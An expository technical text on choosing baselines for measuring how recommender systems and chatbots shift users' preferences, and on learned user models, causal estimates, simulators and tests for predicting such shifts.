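A designer who expects preferences to change but can't simulate the change can write down a rule for it. Farquhar and colleagues assumed in their simulation that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. A more serious rule would draw on studies of how people's tastes develop with age, though these report averages, which are a limited guide to any one person.

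Any preference shift that the rule produces counts as natural. Under the simulation's rule, people's tastes narrow by themselves, so a recommender that narrowed them at the same pace would appear to have no influence. Fitting the rule to data would not fully solve this problem, because most people in any recent data already use recommenders.

### A random feed and the ideal behind it

Natural preference shifts are the changes that would happen without the system's influence. To define them, Carroll and colleagues imagine an "omniscient" user who can access and take in all content directly, rather than through a small, biased slate, and so has full control over how their preferences develop. Because nobody can collect data from such a user, the researchers substitute a feed that picks items at random. This at least removes any steering by the recommender and avoids giving users a skewed idea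 of what is available.

The random feed is also described as an approximation to having no recommender at all. But people without a recommender see what friends mention and what editors put on the front page, while an omniscient person would see everything. The random feed has to stand in for both cases, and it may be far from either.

A random feed also presents the catalogue in its existing proportions. If 80% of a site's videos are sensational, about 80% of its random feed will be too, and a user who develops a taste for sensational videos from that feed counts as having done so naturally. Creators tend to make what recommenders promote, so the catalogue partly reflects earlier recommenders. A comparison with a random feed misses any influence those recommenders have had on users through the catalogue.

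A more practical problem is that most items on a large site would interest any given person very little. Many people on a random feed would probably leave, and those who stayed would be unusual. A company also has little reason to run such a feed for long. Designers will therefore mostly have to estimate its effects with a model of their users.

A random feed also changes preferences. The simulation by Farquhar and colleagues has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random policy caused some drift in preferences. If every feed changes people in some way, for example by getting them used to short videos, a comparison with a random feed will miss that effect because both feeds produce it.

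A 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows how much the "natural" course of preferences can depend on the setting. Tastes are points on a circle, measured in degrees, and users start near 130. They gradually shift toward preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, but also give some weight to their current tastes. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 degrees and especially around 270, and predictable users are easier to engage. Under a random feed, tastes stay fairly spread out but drift toward 80. The long-horizon recommender gathers users on the opposite side of the circle, and the myopic one pushes them the same way less strongly. The drift toward 80 is natural only in the sense that no recommender was optimized to produce it, since it results from the mix of content and from where the researchers placed the predictable regions.

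To measure how far a recommender departs from a baseline, Carroll and colleagues take the items each user picked and score them under two sets of preferences: those the user had by then, and those the user would have had under the baseline. The total gap between the scores averaged 7.6 against initial preferences and 8.6 against the random feed for the long-horizon recommender, and 3.7 against both for the myopic one. The long-horizon recommender is therefore the worse of the two under either baseline.

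This agreement is partly luck, since both recommenders pushed users away from where the random feed was taking them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the random feed moves every user from 130 to 80 degrees. A recommender that held users at 130 would then show no shift against initial preferences but a 50-degree shift against the random feed. One that moved them to 80 would show the reverse. Nothing in the simulation determines which baseline is right.

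### Doing nothing, or doing what a trusted system would do

The inaction policy gives the clearest definition of influence, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a recommender, inaction could mean an empty page, an unsorted list or no platform at all. For a chatbot, it could mean silence or a refusal. Where inaction is especially hard to define, they advise more caution about influence.

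A baseline with no platform has the advantage that researchers can create it, as in the randomized study of Facebook users before the 2018 US election that Kanwal and Tran cite. Comparing against it measures the effect of the whole platform, including friends' posts and the hours it takes up, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. The result also depends on what people do instead. If they move to another site with a similar recommender, the measured difference will be small even if both sites are changing their preferences. For some people, removing the system is itself a drastic change. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year won't simply return to their earlier life when it is taken away.

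Using a trusted default policy as the baseline avoids having to define inaction. The default could be an editor's front page or an older version of the recommender. This baseline permits whatever influence the default has, which is a drawback if nobody has checked the default. If a company uses its current recommender as the default, any preference shifts that system causes are counted as zero.

If a company compares each release only with the one before, it can miss a large shift that builds up gradually. Suppose each new version moves users' preferences 5 degrees further than the last, and the company allows up to 10 degrees per release. Every release passes, but after twelve of them users' preferences are 60 degrees from where the first version would have left them. The company can avoid this by keeping one old version as a fixed reference. Restarting the comparison from the person's current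 state at each step can hide gradual change in the same way.

### A human in the same role

Some systems are supposed to change people. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it may be a human tutor. A tutor who gets a bored student to enjoy algebra has changed the student's preferences in a way few parents would object to. An AI tutor that did the same would show a large induced shift relative to inaction, but might show none relative to a good human tutor.

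Using human tutors as the baseline requires evidence of how they affect their students' interests over a similar period, which is harder to obtain than evidence about test scores. The result also depends on which human is chosen. A company that sells things through a chatbot could make the chatbot look restrained by comparing it with the company's pushiest salesperson. Even a comparison with a well-chosen human can mislead if it ignores scale. Thousands of human tutors have different enthusiasms, so their influences partly cancel out across a country, whereas a single AI tutor may nudge all its students toward the same interests.

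### People whom an earlier system has already changed

All these comparisons start from the user's initial preferences, which an earlier system may already have shifted. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the comparison begins. If the new system keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories, his preferences stay the same and the comparison shows no shift. If it stops, he returns to the views he held before he became one, and the comparison shows a large shift. Carroll and colleagues add that if Bob recovered by chance, a system trained to satisfy his initial preferences would convert him again.

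Comparing with inaction gives the better answer here only because Bob returns to his old views if the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, he would remain a conspiracy theorist under inaction too, and further exposure would appear to have no effect on him.

Carroll and colleagues propose going back to the start. For a particular user, they ask how that person's preferences would have developed if the platform had used the new policy $\pi'$ from the user's first day. Let $z_0$ be the person's internal state, including preferences, on that day, and let $D$ be the record of what the old system showed and what the person chose. The estimate is then

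$$P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid D) = \sum_{z_0} P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid z_0)\, P(z_0 \mid D).$$

The designer first uses the user's record to infer her likely initial preferences, then predicts how each would change under the new policy. Suppose the record suggests a 70% chance that she initially preferred dry journalism and a 30% chance that she preferred sensational news. If the new policy would leave 90% of the first kind of user and 20% of the second preferring dry journalism, the chance that she would prefer it under that policy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

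Outside a simulation, nobody knows these probabilities. The researchers therefore train one model to infer people's first preferences from their later choices, and another to predict how people with those first preferences develop. No record contains the alternative history, so nobody can check the result for an individual, and it becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the old ones. If the records begin after a system has already made everyone's preferences similar, they contain little information about what those preferences were before. Even records that begin on a person's first day on a platform come after years of exposure to other platforms.

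### Baselines that contain harm

Suppose a man is becoming addicted to gambling and, left alone, will be gambling five evenings a week by the end of the year. One assistant helps him lose interest, so that he gambles only once a month. Another never mentions the subject. If the baseline is inaction, the first assistant has caused a large preference shift and the second none, so a penalty on induced shifts would favor the second.

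Kanwal and Tran consider the no-intervention baseline in their framework suitable for limiting manipulation, but they concede that it is insufficient when the course people are already on involves harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that protecting people's agency in such cases may require intervention.

The measurement in the gambling example is correct, because the first assistant did change the man, but the size of the change is not a measure of harm. A designer can keep inaction as the baseline for attributing the change and judge the change separately, for example by whether the man asked for help or by what a good addiction counsellor would have done. This requires someone to list which natural courses are harmful. Gambling addiction is easy to classify, but a teenager's growing devotion to a video game is much harder. A company that could add to the list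 whenever it liked could justify almost any influence as a rescue.

### The non-profiled feed under EU law

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal study of online advertising, this roughly means a version without personalization. Such a version looks like a ready-made baseline that millions of people could use.

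The law excludes a method but doesn't prescribe a replacement. When TikTok (2023) introduced its option in Europe, the non-personalized main feed showed videos popular locally or worldwide. Their popularity depends on what other people watch, and most of those people presumably use the personalized feed. A comparison with the non-personalized feed would therefore miss any shift that the recommender had caused in everybody. TikTok also has a "Refresh" function, which shows popular videos as if the person had just signed up, but it doesn't restore the tastes they had then.

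A chronological feed is perhaps the most common baseline in research on how ranking amplifies certain content, as Carroll and colleagues note. It is easy to define and needs no model of the user. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram can now choose one that shows posts from the accounts they follow, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. But a chronological feed favors accounts that post often, and people may have followed some of those accounts because the platform suggested them.

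Users have also had trouble keeping the non-profiled feed switched on. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Meta's apps returned users to the profiled feed in every new session, and even when they moved between sections of an app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 a court ordered Meta to make the choice persistent and easy to reach. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order in March, and Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order protects only users in the Netherlands, and the European Commission has issued no guidance on how the feed should work. If the setting resets each session, few people will spend long enough on the non-profiled feed to reveal a slow change in their preferences.

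Even if users kept personalization switched off, comparing them with other users wouldn't isolate its effect, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Little is known about how many people switch it off. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still seeking outside experts to find out how often users change such settings. The two feeds may also differ in more than the choice of posts. Bits of Freedom complained that choosing the non-profiled feed removed important functions from the apps, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disregarded the complaint because the group had attached no claim to it. If users of that feed change differently, any missing functions could be the cause.

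Audits don't fill the gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audit reports under the Act, found that Meta's auditors had confirmed that the option was available and easy to access. That check covers the interface and doesn't measure what the feed does to people.

The non-profiled feed is useful as a legal right, but in its present form it is a poor baseline. It could become a good one for measuring the effect of personalization if a platform randomly assigned willing users to it, as in feed experiments, and kept them on it for months with the same interface as everyone else. Even then, the comparison would miss any effects that both feeds have on their users.

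### Which baseline for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable baseline | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting change within a session or a few days | Initial preferences | Over longer periods, ordinary development counts as influence |
| Estimating the effect of a recommender's selection before deployment | Random feed, simulated with a user model | Reflects the catalogue and changes preferences itself |
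| Estimating drift when no simulation is possible | Assumed rule of natural drift | Anything written into the rule counts as natural |
| Measuring the effect of a whole platform | No platform | Depends on what people do instead |
| Checking successive versions of a system | One fixed, trusted earlier version | Any harm the earlier version does goes uncounted |
| Measuring the effect of personalization on real users | Chronological or other non-profiled feed, randomly assigned, with the same interface | Past recommendations shape what people follow and what is popular |
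| Judging an AI tutor, coach or counsellor | A good human in the same role | Someone must choose the human, and one system reaches far more people |
| Studying users whom an earlier system has changed | Estimated course from their first day under another policy | Nobody can check the estimate for an individual |
| Helping people out of addiction or another harmful course | Inaction to attribute the change, with a separate judgement of whether it is good | Someone must decide which courses are harmful |

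## Predicting how a policy would change its users' preferences

Many of these baselines describe feeds that real users have never had, and the policy under review may not be in use yet. To compare the policy with a baseline, a designer has to predict how users' preferences would develop under each.

Before 2022, researchers studied a recommender's effects on people by analysing logs, by experimenting on real users, or by writing down a rule for how people change and simulating it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) also used simulation, but they learned the rule from logs. The designer still has to supply a formula for how people choose from a slate of recommendations, given their preferences.

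### A hidden state that shows only in choices

A user's internal state $z_t$ contains their preferences $u_t$ and other things, such as what they expect the feed to show. After the user picks an item $x_t$ from the slate $s_t$, the state moves to $z_{t+1}$ with probability $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$. This is a hidden Markov model, and it is "non-homogeneous" because the transition probabilities depend on the slate, which can change at each step.

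A designer who knew these probabilities could track a user by exact inference, which alternates between two calculations. The first weighs each possible state by how well it explains the latest choice:

$$P(z_t \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}) \propto P(x_t \mid s_t, z_t)\, P(z_t \mid s_{0:t-1}, x_{0:t-1}).$$

The second moves the result forward by one step:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{z_t} P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)\, P(z_t \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

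After the record ends, the designer repeats only the second calculation, using the slates the new policy would show. Nobody knows the probabilities for real people, so the method trains a neural network to approximate the answer without them.

### From preferences to choices

The formula that links preferences to choices is the conditional logit model, which economists use widely:

$$P(x \mid s, u) = \frac{e^{\beta x^\top u}}{\sum_{y \in s} e^{\beta y^\top u}}.$$

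The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the item they value most. At $\beta = 0$ the user picks at random. The reader with preferences (2, 1) values a dry report at 2 and a sensational story at 1. When she chooses between one of each at $\beta = 1$, she picks the dry report with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%. At $\beta = 4$ the probability is 98%.

Carroll and colleagues describe a slate by the share of each type of item in it, so they multiply each term by the corresponding share. If 80% of the slate is sensational, the same reader with $\beta = 1$ picks a dry report only 40% of the time. Her tastes haven't changed, and the formula accounts for the slate's effect on her choices. If we only counted her clicks, we would conclude that she had come to prefer sensational news.

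### Training a network on choices alone

The network receives a user's slates and choices up to step $t$ and produces a belief about the user's preferences at step $t+1$, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. The choice formula then converts this belief into a prediction about the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, u_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

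Suppose the network gives a 60% chance that a reader has preferences (2, 1) and a 40% chance that she has (0, 3). Someone with preferences (2, 1) would pick the dry report from an even slate 73% of the time, and someone with (0, 3) would pick it only 5% of the time. The predicted chance that she picks the dry report is therefore 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 46%. If she picks it, the training error is $-\ln 0.46$, or 0.78. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error over all recorded choices.

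The network is trained to predict users' choices, without any data on their preferences. Its output is an estimate of those preferences only because the formula converts it into predicted choices. If people who see many sensational stories tend to pick more of them later, even from balanced slates, the network can predict this only by shifting its estimate of their preferences. It therefore learns how preferences change without anyone writing down a rule.

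Any sequence model would work. Carroll and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two layers and two attention heads. Since tastes in their simulation are points on a circle, the network could represent the probability of each taste as a weighted mixture of four bell-shaped curves around that circle. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can show that a record fits two quite different kinds of user.

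### Rolling users forward under a new policy

To forecast a user's preferences at a later step $H$ under a new policy, the designer runs the network in a loop:

1. Feed the user's real record to the network and obtain a belief about their next preferences.
2. Let the new policy choose a slate, given the record so far.
3. Use the belief and the choice formula to calculate the chance of each choice, and draw one at random.
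4. Add the slate and the simulated choice to the record as if they were real, and return to the first step until the simulation reaches step $H$.
5. Repeat the whole simulation many times and average the beliefs at each step.

Because the draws are random, each run can simulate a different person the user might be. The reader above picks the dry report in about 46% of runs. Leaving aside any change in her tastes, the believed probability that she has preferences (2, 1) should rise to 96% in those runs and fall to 30% in the others. The policy also reacts to her simulated choices, so the runs diverge further, and their average shows the spread of preferences she might end up with.

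Doing this for every user gives a forecast for the whole population. The loop can also start from an empty record to simulate a typical new user.

### Recovering the preferences a person started with

Carroll and colleagues train two more networks of the same kind to estimate how the same user's preferences would have developed if another policy had been in place from the first day.

One works backwards. It receives everything after the user's first choice and produces a belief about the preferences behind that choice. The first choice is the answer that the network must predict in training, so it can't also be part of the input. The designer adds it afterwards:

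$$P(u_0 \mid s_{0:T}, x_{0:T}) \propto P(x_0 \mid s_0, u_0)\, P(u_0 \mid s_{1:T}, x_{1:T}).$$

A reader's later behaviour might fit initial preferences of (2, 1) and (0, 3) equally well, leaving each with a 50% chance. If her first choice from an even slate was a dry report, the chance that she started at (2, 1) rises to 94%.

The other network again predicts forward in time, but it also takes the belief about initial preferences as an input. It is trained to predict each user's actual choices, so it learns how people with different initial preferences develop. The designer then runs the simulation loop from an empty record, using the user's estimated initial preferences and the other policy's slates.

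The network recovers only the user's preferences, whereas exact inference would recover their whole initial state, including their expectations about the feed.

### How accurate the method was

Carroll and colleagues checked the estimates against the true preferences of their simulated users, whose tastes change under a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their own next preferences. The rule gives a weight of 0.9 to how a user's current preferences would rate the upcoming items and 0.1 to how the new preferences would rate them. The users also expected the next slate to exaggerate the current mix, so a user who saw a slate that was 60% sensational and 40% dry would expect the next one to be about 77% sensational.

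The researchers simulated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, trained the networks on 7,500, and tested them on the remaining 2,500. In half the histories, the recommender chose slates concentrated around random points on the circle. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time and a concentrated slate the other 20%.

On the test histories, the network predicted users' next preferences and choices about as well as exact inference, even though exact inference used the true rule for how preferences change. The backward network was also nearly as accurate as exact inference. Estimates of how users' preferences would have developed under a random feed were somewhat worse, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the loss of information about the initial state and to the change of policy.

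They also gave the network a wrong choice model, whose formula for $\beta$ varied around the circle differently from the true one. The predictions stayed close to those of exact inference, though they got worse as the error in the formula grew. A wrong formula also raised the error in predicting choices, so a designer can compare candidate formulas by measuring that error on real data.

For 1,000 simulated new users shown a random feed, the method predicted a pattern of preference change similar to the true one. This was a fairly easy test, because much of the training data came from a policy close to random.

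The long-horizon recommender was a harder test of the method. The learned model estimated the recommender's gap from initial preferences at about 4.3 (true value 7.6) and its gap from the random feed at about 3.5 (true value 8.6). The model still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty on preference shifts. This suggests the method is better at comparing policies than at measuring how much a manipulative policy changes people.

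### What choices cannot reveal

Learning the choice formula from the logs as well is difficult because a change in choices could then have two explanations. If the reader stops picking dry reports, she may have lost her taste for them, or she may have started clicking on whatever is at the top. The Baum–Welch algorithm learns both parts of a hidden Markov model together. But Carroll and colleagues note that it requires the size of the hidden state to be known and the state to change in a simple, linear way, and neither condition is likely to hold for people.

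The designer could avoid the formula by predicting only behaviour, but would then have no estimate of preferences to compare with a baseline.

Any fixed formula for predicting preference change will be wrong about some people. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who click less because they don't want the platform to change their opinions. In its simulations, users who steadily reduced their clicking returned to their original opinions, while those who clicked as before drifted furthest. Under a standard logit model, the reduced clicking would imply a loss of interest.

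Even with the right formula, different beliefs about preferences can fit the same choices, because logit choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the items' values. The person described earlier scored being left alone at 5 and an influencing action at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. The difference is 5 in both states, so if both were items on a slate, her chance of choosing each would stay the same. A designer who relied on her choices would miss the preference shift that gave the system its reward.

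Letting users pick nothing would help show whether they have come to value everything more, because they would then refuse less often if the value of picking nothing stayed fixed. Carroll and colleagues suggest this option but did not include it in their simulation. Similarly, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on choices as doubling every preference. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all preferences the same strength and letting only their direction vary. That restriction and the shape of the belief curves were enough to recover good estimates in their experiment, but the shape of real preferences is unknown.

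*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) proves that two models can divide the same behaviour differently between stable preferences and passing circumstances and still predict identical interactions, however much data of the same kind is collected. Comparing their prediction errors therefore can't show which division is correct. To choose between the models, researchers have to restrict the kinds of model they consider and have data with enough variation.

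A simulation in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that biased users can behave almost the same as unbiased users who face different rewards. Users in both groups chose repeatedly among four options. Over 100 rounds, the share of users picking any option never differed between the groups by more than 0.045, which was within the range of chance. Observing these users' choices is therefore not enough to tell whether their judgement is distorted or their situation is different.

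Lasting differences between people can also look like changes in preference. Suppose half the users of a site have always liked cooking videos and half never have. Users who watched one last week will be much more likely to watch one this week, even if no video has changed anyone's taste. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes true dynamics, in which past choices affect later ones, from spurious dynamics, which come from these lasting differences. A network trained to predict the next choice can become more accurate by learning either, so its accuracy doesn't show how much of each it has learned.

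### Policies unlike those in the data

The network's predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar policies because it has learned only how people respond to the sequences of slates in its training data. In the simulation, those slates pointed at random places on the circle, so histories in which every slate pushed towards the same place were presumably rare. The long-horizon recommender pushed persistently in one direction, which may explain why the learned model underestimated its effect.

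The loop can make this worse because each simulated choice becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A small early error can lead to a history unlike any in the data, where the network's next prediction will be even less accurate. Carroll and colleagues hope to address this with logs from many different policies, which large platforms probably have.

Even a varied set of policies may leave gaps in the data, though. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows it to them, and so receives little evidence that could correct the estimate. A user model trained on the same logs also lacks this evidence, so it will have the least data on what happens when a new policy shows people things that old policies rarely showed them.

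*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports similar failures in user simulators for conversational systems. When the system changed, the simulators distorted behaviour and lost variety. Giving the simulator a description of the new policy reduced the problem. Guiding it at each step using only what had happened so far also helped. Over six or more steps, one measure of variance was 1.44 with this guidance, compared with 7.19 under standard training.

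### Writing the rule of change by hand

The older approach uses a hand-written rule, which can be applied to any policy, including unfamiliar ones. But the rule determines much of the result.

In the model of Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, the recommender gives each item a score $s$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The user's true probability differs from this by

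$$\gamma\, \alpha(s)\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s e^{-s^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and $K$ is about 2.33. The factor $\alpha(s)$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, is $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones. For a user with $\gamma = 0.5$ and an item with a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance of a like and the true chance is 79%. At a score of 2, the two figures are 88.1% and 88.6%. The shift is therefore large for mild interest and very small for firm opinions.

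The recommender receives more likes than it predicted, raises the score, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary in every feature, the only equilibrium is a user with no leanings, and that it is unstable, so anyone who starts with some leaning moves steadily away from it. In their simulations, a user with an interest in problematic content saw more and more of it even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, because ordinary items that resembled it served as a bridge to that content.

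The proof has limited bearing on real people because the function $r(s)$ always has the same sign as the score. Users in this model can therefore only become more attached to what they like and more averse to what they don't, and they never get bored. The researchers also ran a three-week experiment at Facebook, with 37,000 people in each group, all of whom had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity. Showing people less of it raised their overall interaction by up to 2%. This supports the remedy, but it doesn't test the drift function, because the experiment didn't measure preferences.

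A simpler rule appears in the work of Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. After each recommendation, preferences $\psi_t$ move part of the way towards the item shown, $w_t$:

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \beta_t (w_t - \psi_t).$$

The user's sensitivity, $\beta_t$, decreases over time because early experiences tend to matter most. If $\beta_t$ is 0.1, a user at (0.2, 0.7) who sees an item at (1, 0) moves to (0.28, 0.63). The recommender treats preferences as fixed. A number $a$ sets how strongly it favours the items that seem best, and at $a = 0$ it picks at random.

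The analysis shows that the recommender's estimate can still end up matching the user's preferences, partly because those preferences have shifted. If $a$, which controls how strongly the recommender exploits what it knows, is small enough, all users end up with the same preferences regardless of their initial ones. When $a$ is large, there can be several possible outcomes, and a user's initial preferences determine which one they reach. In an example with three items, the change from one outcome to several happens as $a$ rises from 7 to 8. A small change in $a$ could therefore greatly alter users' long-run preferences, and a ten-step forecast might not show this. However, the result depends on the assumption that users' preferences shift towards whatever they see, including things they dislike.

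Psychological research can constrain such rules. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei et al., 2022) bases its rules on three known effects. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the research the paper reviews, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. A modeller who used the wrong figure would misestimate the effect by a factor of nearly seven.

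Researchers can also take a middle approach and fix only the general form of the rule. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) considers users who choose repeatedly between two options. It assumes that the more someone has chosen an option, the more likely they are to choose it again, and estimates the shape of this relationship from the data. This is more flexible than a fixed formula, but it cannot represent users who get bored of an option as they keep choosing it.

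### Causal estimates from logs

Methods from causal inference distinguish observing a system from intervening in it. People who receive many recommendations for horror films watch many horror films, but the recommender chose those people because they like horror. The designer wants to know what would happen if the recommender showed people horror films regardless of their tastes.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CSRec*, treat each recommendation as an intervention, written $\text{do}(S_t)$, which sets what the user sees. A user's decision $D_t$ then depends on the recommendation, the user's preferences $P_t$ and the previous decision:

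$$P(D_t \mid \text{do}(S_t, \ldots, S_1), P_t) = \sum_{D_{t-1}} P(D_t \mid S_t, D_{t-1}, P_t)\, P(D_{t-1} \mid \text{do}(S_{t-1}, \ldots, S_1), P_t).$$

Suppose a shopper accepts today's recommendation with probability 0.6 if she accepted yesterday's and 0.3 if she rejected it. If she had an even chance of accepting yesterday's, the probability that she accepts today's is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Unlike models trained only on purchases, this one can represent how a rejected recommendation affects later decisions.

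However, the formula holds preferences fixed at $P_t$, so it isolates the recommender's influence on users' decisions, not on their preferences. Liu and colleagues also leave out the feedback loop created when a user's decision affects the next recommendation.

Causal estimates from logs are easy to get wrong, even for a company that records every feature its recommender uses. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers routinely drop or simplify some of those features. If a recommender shows more horror late at night, when people watch more of it anyway, an analyst who leaves out the time of day will attribute the extra viewing to the recommender.

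Random variation in what people see gets around this. The largest example comes from Netflix, where Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing by about two million users. It resembles the model of Carroll and colleagues in two ways: it uses a logit formula, and a network computes each person's current preferences from what they have watched. Viewers can also choose to watch nothing, an option whose value the researchers set at zero. The value of title $j$ to user $i$ at time $t$ is

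$$v_{ijt} = A_{it} B_j^\top + \text{bonus}_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt},$$

where $A_{it}$ represents the user's preferences, $B_j$ the title's features and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ chance. The bonus applies only if the homepage recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and its position. It lets the model separate a choice that reflects taste from one that happened because the title was on the screen. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the random exploration that Netflix's recommender does in order to learn.

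They then simulated other recommendation policies. In the simulations, random recommendations reduced the share of people watching something on a given day by 16%, recommendations by popularity by 12%, and the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4%. To check the model, they ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing certain categories more and others less. The model's predictions of where viewing would go had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

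This is strong evidence that a learned model can predict how real people's choices respond to a changed slate, but much weaker evidence about preference shifts. The value $A_{it}$ changes as a person watches more, but this could be because their tastes have changed or because the model has learned more about tastes they always had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

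### Learned user models since 2022

Newer user models often include language models and aim to stay realistic over long interactions. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user three hidden states that change over time, intended to capture things like fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. It adjusts these states to match patterns inferred from real logs. This addresses the worry that a change in clicking might reflect tiredness instead of taste, but the model defines the states, so nobody can confirm that its "fatigue" matches what tired people feel.

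Any such model seems limited in how well it can predict an individual. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) attributes 48% of its model's errors to the randomness of people's choices or to circumstances the model had no data on. Randomness matters less for averages over a population, provided the errors aren't biased in one direction.

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators against an experiment in which a large Asian shopping platform compared two ways of ranking products. The study ran the same comparison in several simulators with 10,000 simulated shoppers and measured the effect on clicks. The table shows five simulators trained on shopping behaviour. A perfect simulator would score 1 in the last column.

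| Simulator | Share of next actions predicted correctly | Simulated effect divided by real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 0.16 |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 0.02 |
| STA | 29% | 0.30 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 0.19 |
| OPTD | 32% | 0.71 |

OPTD, the researchers' own method, trains the simulator on its own output as well as on real records, which should reduce how much errors build up in long simulations. It predicts the next action only slightly better than Customer-R1, but its estimate of the policy's effect is far closer to the real one. AlignUSER predicts more actions correctly than Shop-R1 but almost entirely misses the effect. Accuracy on the next choice, which Carroll and colleagues could measure on real data, is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will predict the consequences of a new policy.

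All five simulators in the table underestimated the effect. Two general-purpose models from OpenAI overestimated it, GPT-6-Sol by a factor of 1.58 and GPT-6-Luna by a factor of 2.15. The comparison covers one pair of policies and counts clicks, so a simulator could do well on it and still be wrong about how shoppers' preferences change.

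## Testing the estimates on real people

Real people, unlike the simulated users of Carroll and colleagues, have no recorded true preferences to compare with an estimate. A designer can only test the estimate's predictions, such as what a person will choose next, how they will answer a survey, or how two groups shown different feeds will differ. A wrong prediction is evidence against the estimate, but a correct one supports it only partly because different estimates can lead to the same prediction.

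### Predicting choices the model has not seen

The easiest test to run is to hide part of the logs during training and measure how well the model predicts the hidden choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that success on this test can give designers some confidence in using a model to evaluate preference shifts. How much confidence it gives depends on what the designer hides. Scattered single choices are easy to predict because the model has trained on the same person's choices from the days before and after. Hiding the last month of every record tests whether the model can forecast. Hiding all the logs from one earlier policy is a harder test still, and the closest to the real task of judging a policy that nobody has used.

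The designer also needs to compare the full model with one in which tastes differ between people but never change. If the full model predicts later choices no better, the logs are no evidence for the shifts it estimates. If it does predict better, people's behaviour probably did change in a way the model picked up, but the recommender may not have caused the change. The Netflix experiment was a stronger test of cause and effect, but it measured viewing rather than tastes.

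### Asking people before and after

Surveys can measure preferences that people have no chance to express by clicking. To test a user model, a designer can survey people when they join and again some months later, keep the answers out of the training data, and check whether the people with the largest estimated shifts also report the largest changes. If the estimated shifts and reported changes are unrelated, either the model or the survey questions are flawed.

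A before-and-after survey can't show what caused a change in preferences. For example, if Facebook users were surveyed in August and December 2020, the presidential election in between could have changed their answers regardless of what was in their feeds.

The timing of the questions also affects what they measure. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users reported how they felt about their political opponents after reading individual tweets. They tended to feel more negative after tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after tweets from a chronological timeline. These answers show a tweet's immediate effect, and the researchers leave open whether the effect lasts.

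### Assigning feeds at random

Random assignment deals with the election problem because both groups live through the same events. Any difference between them too large to be chance must come from the feed.

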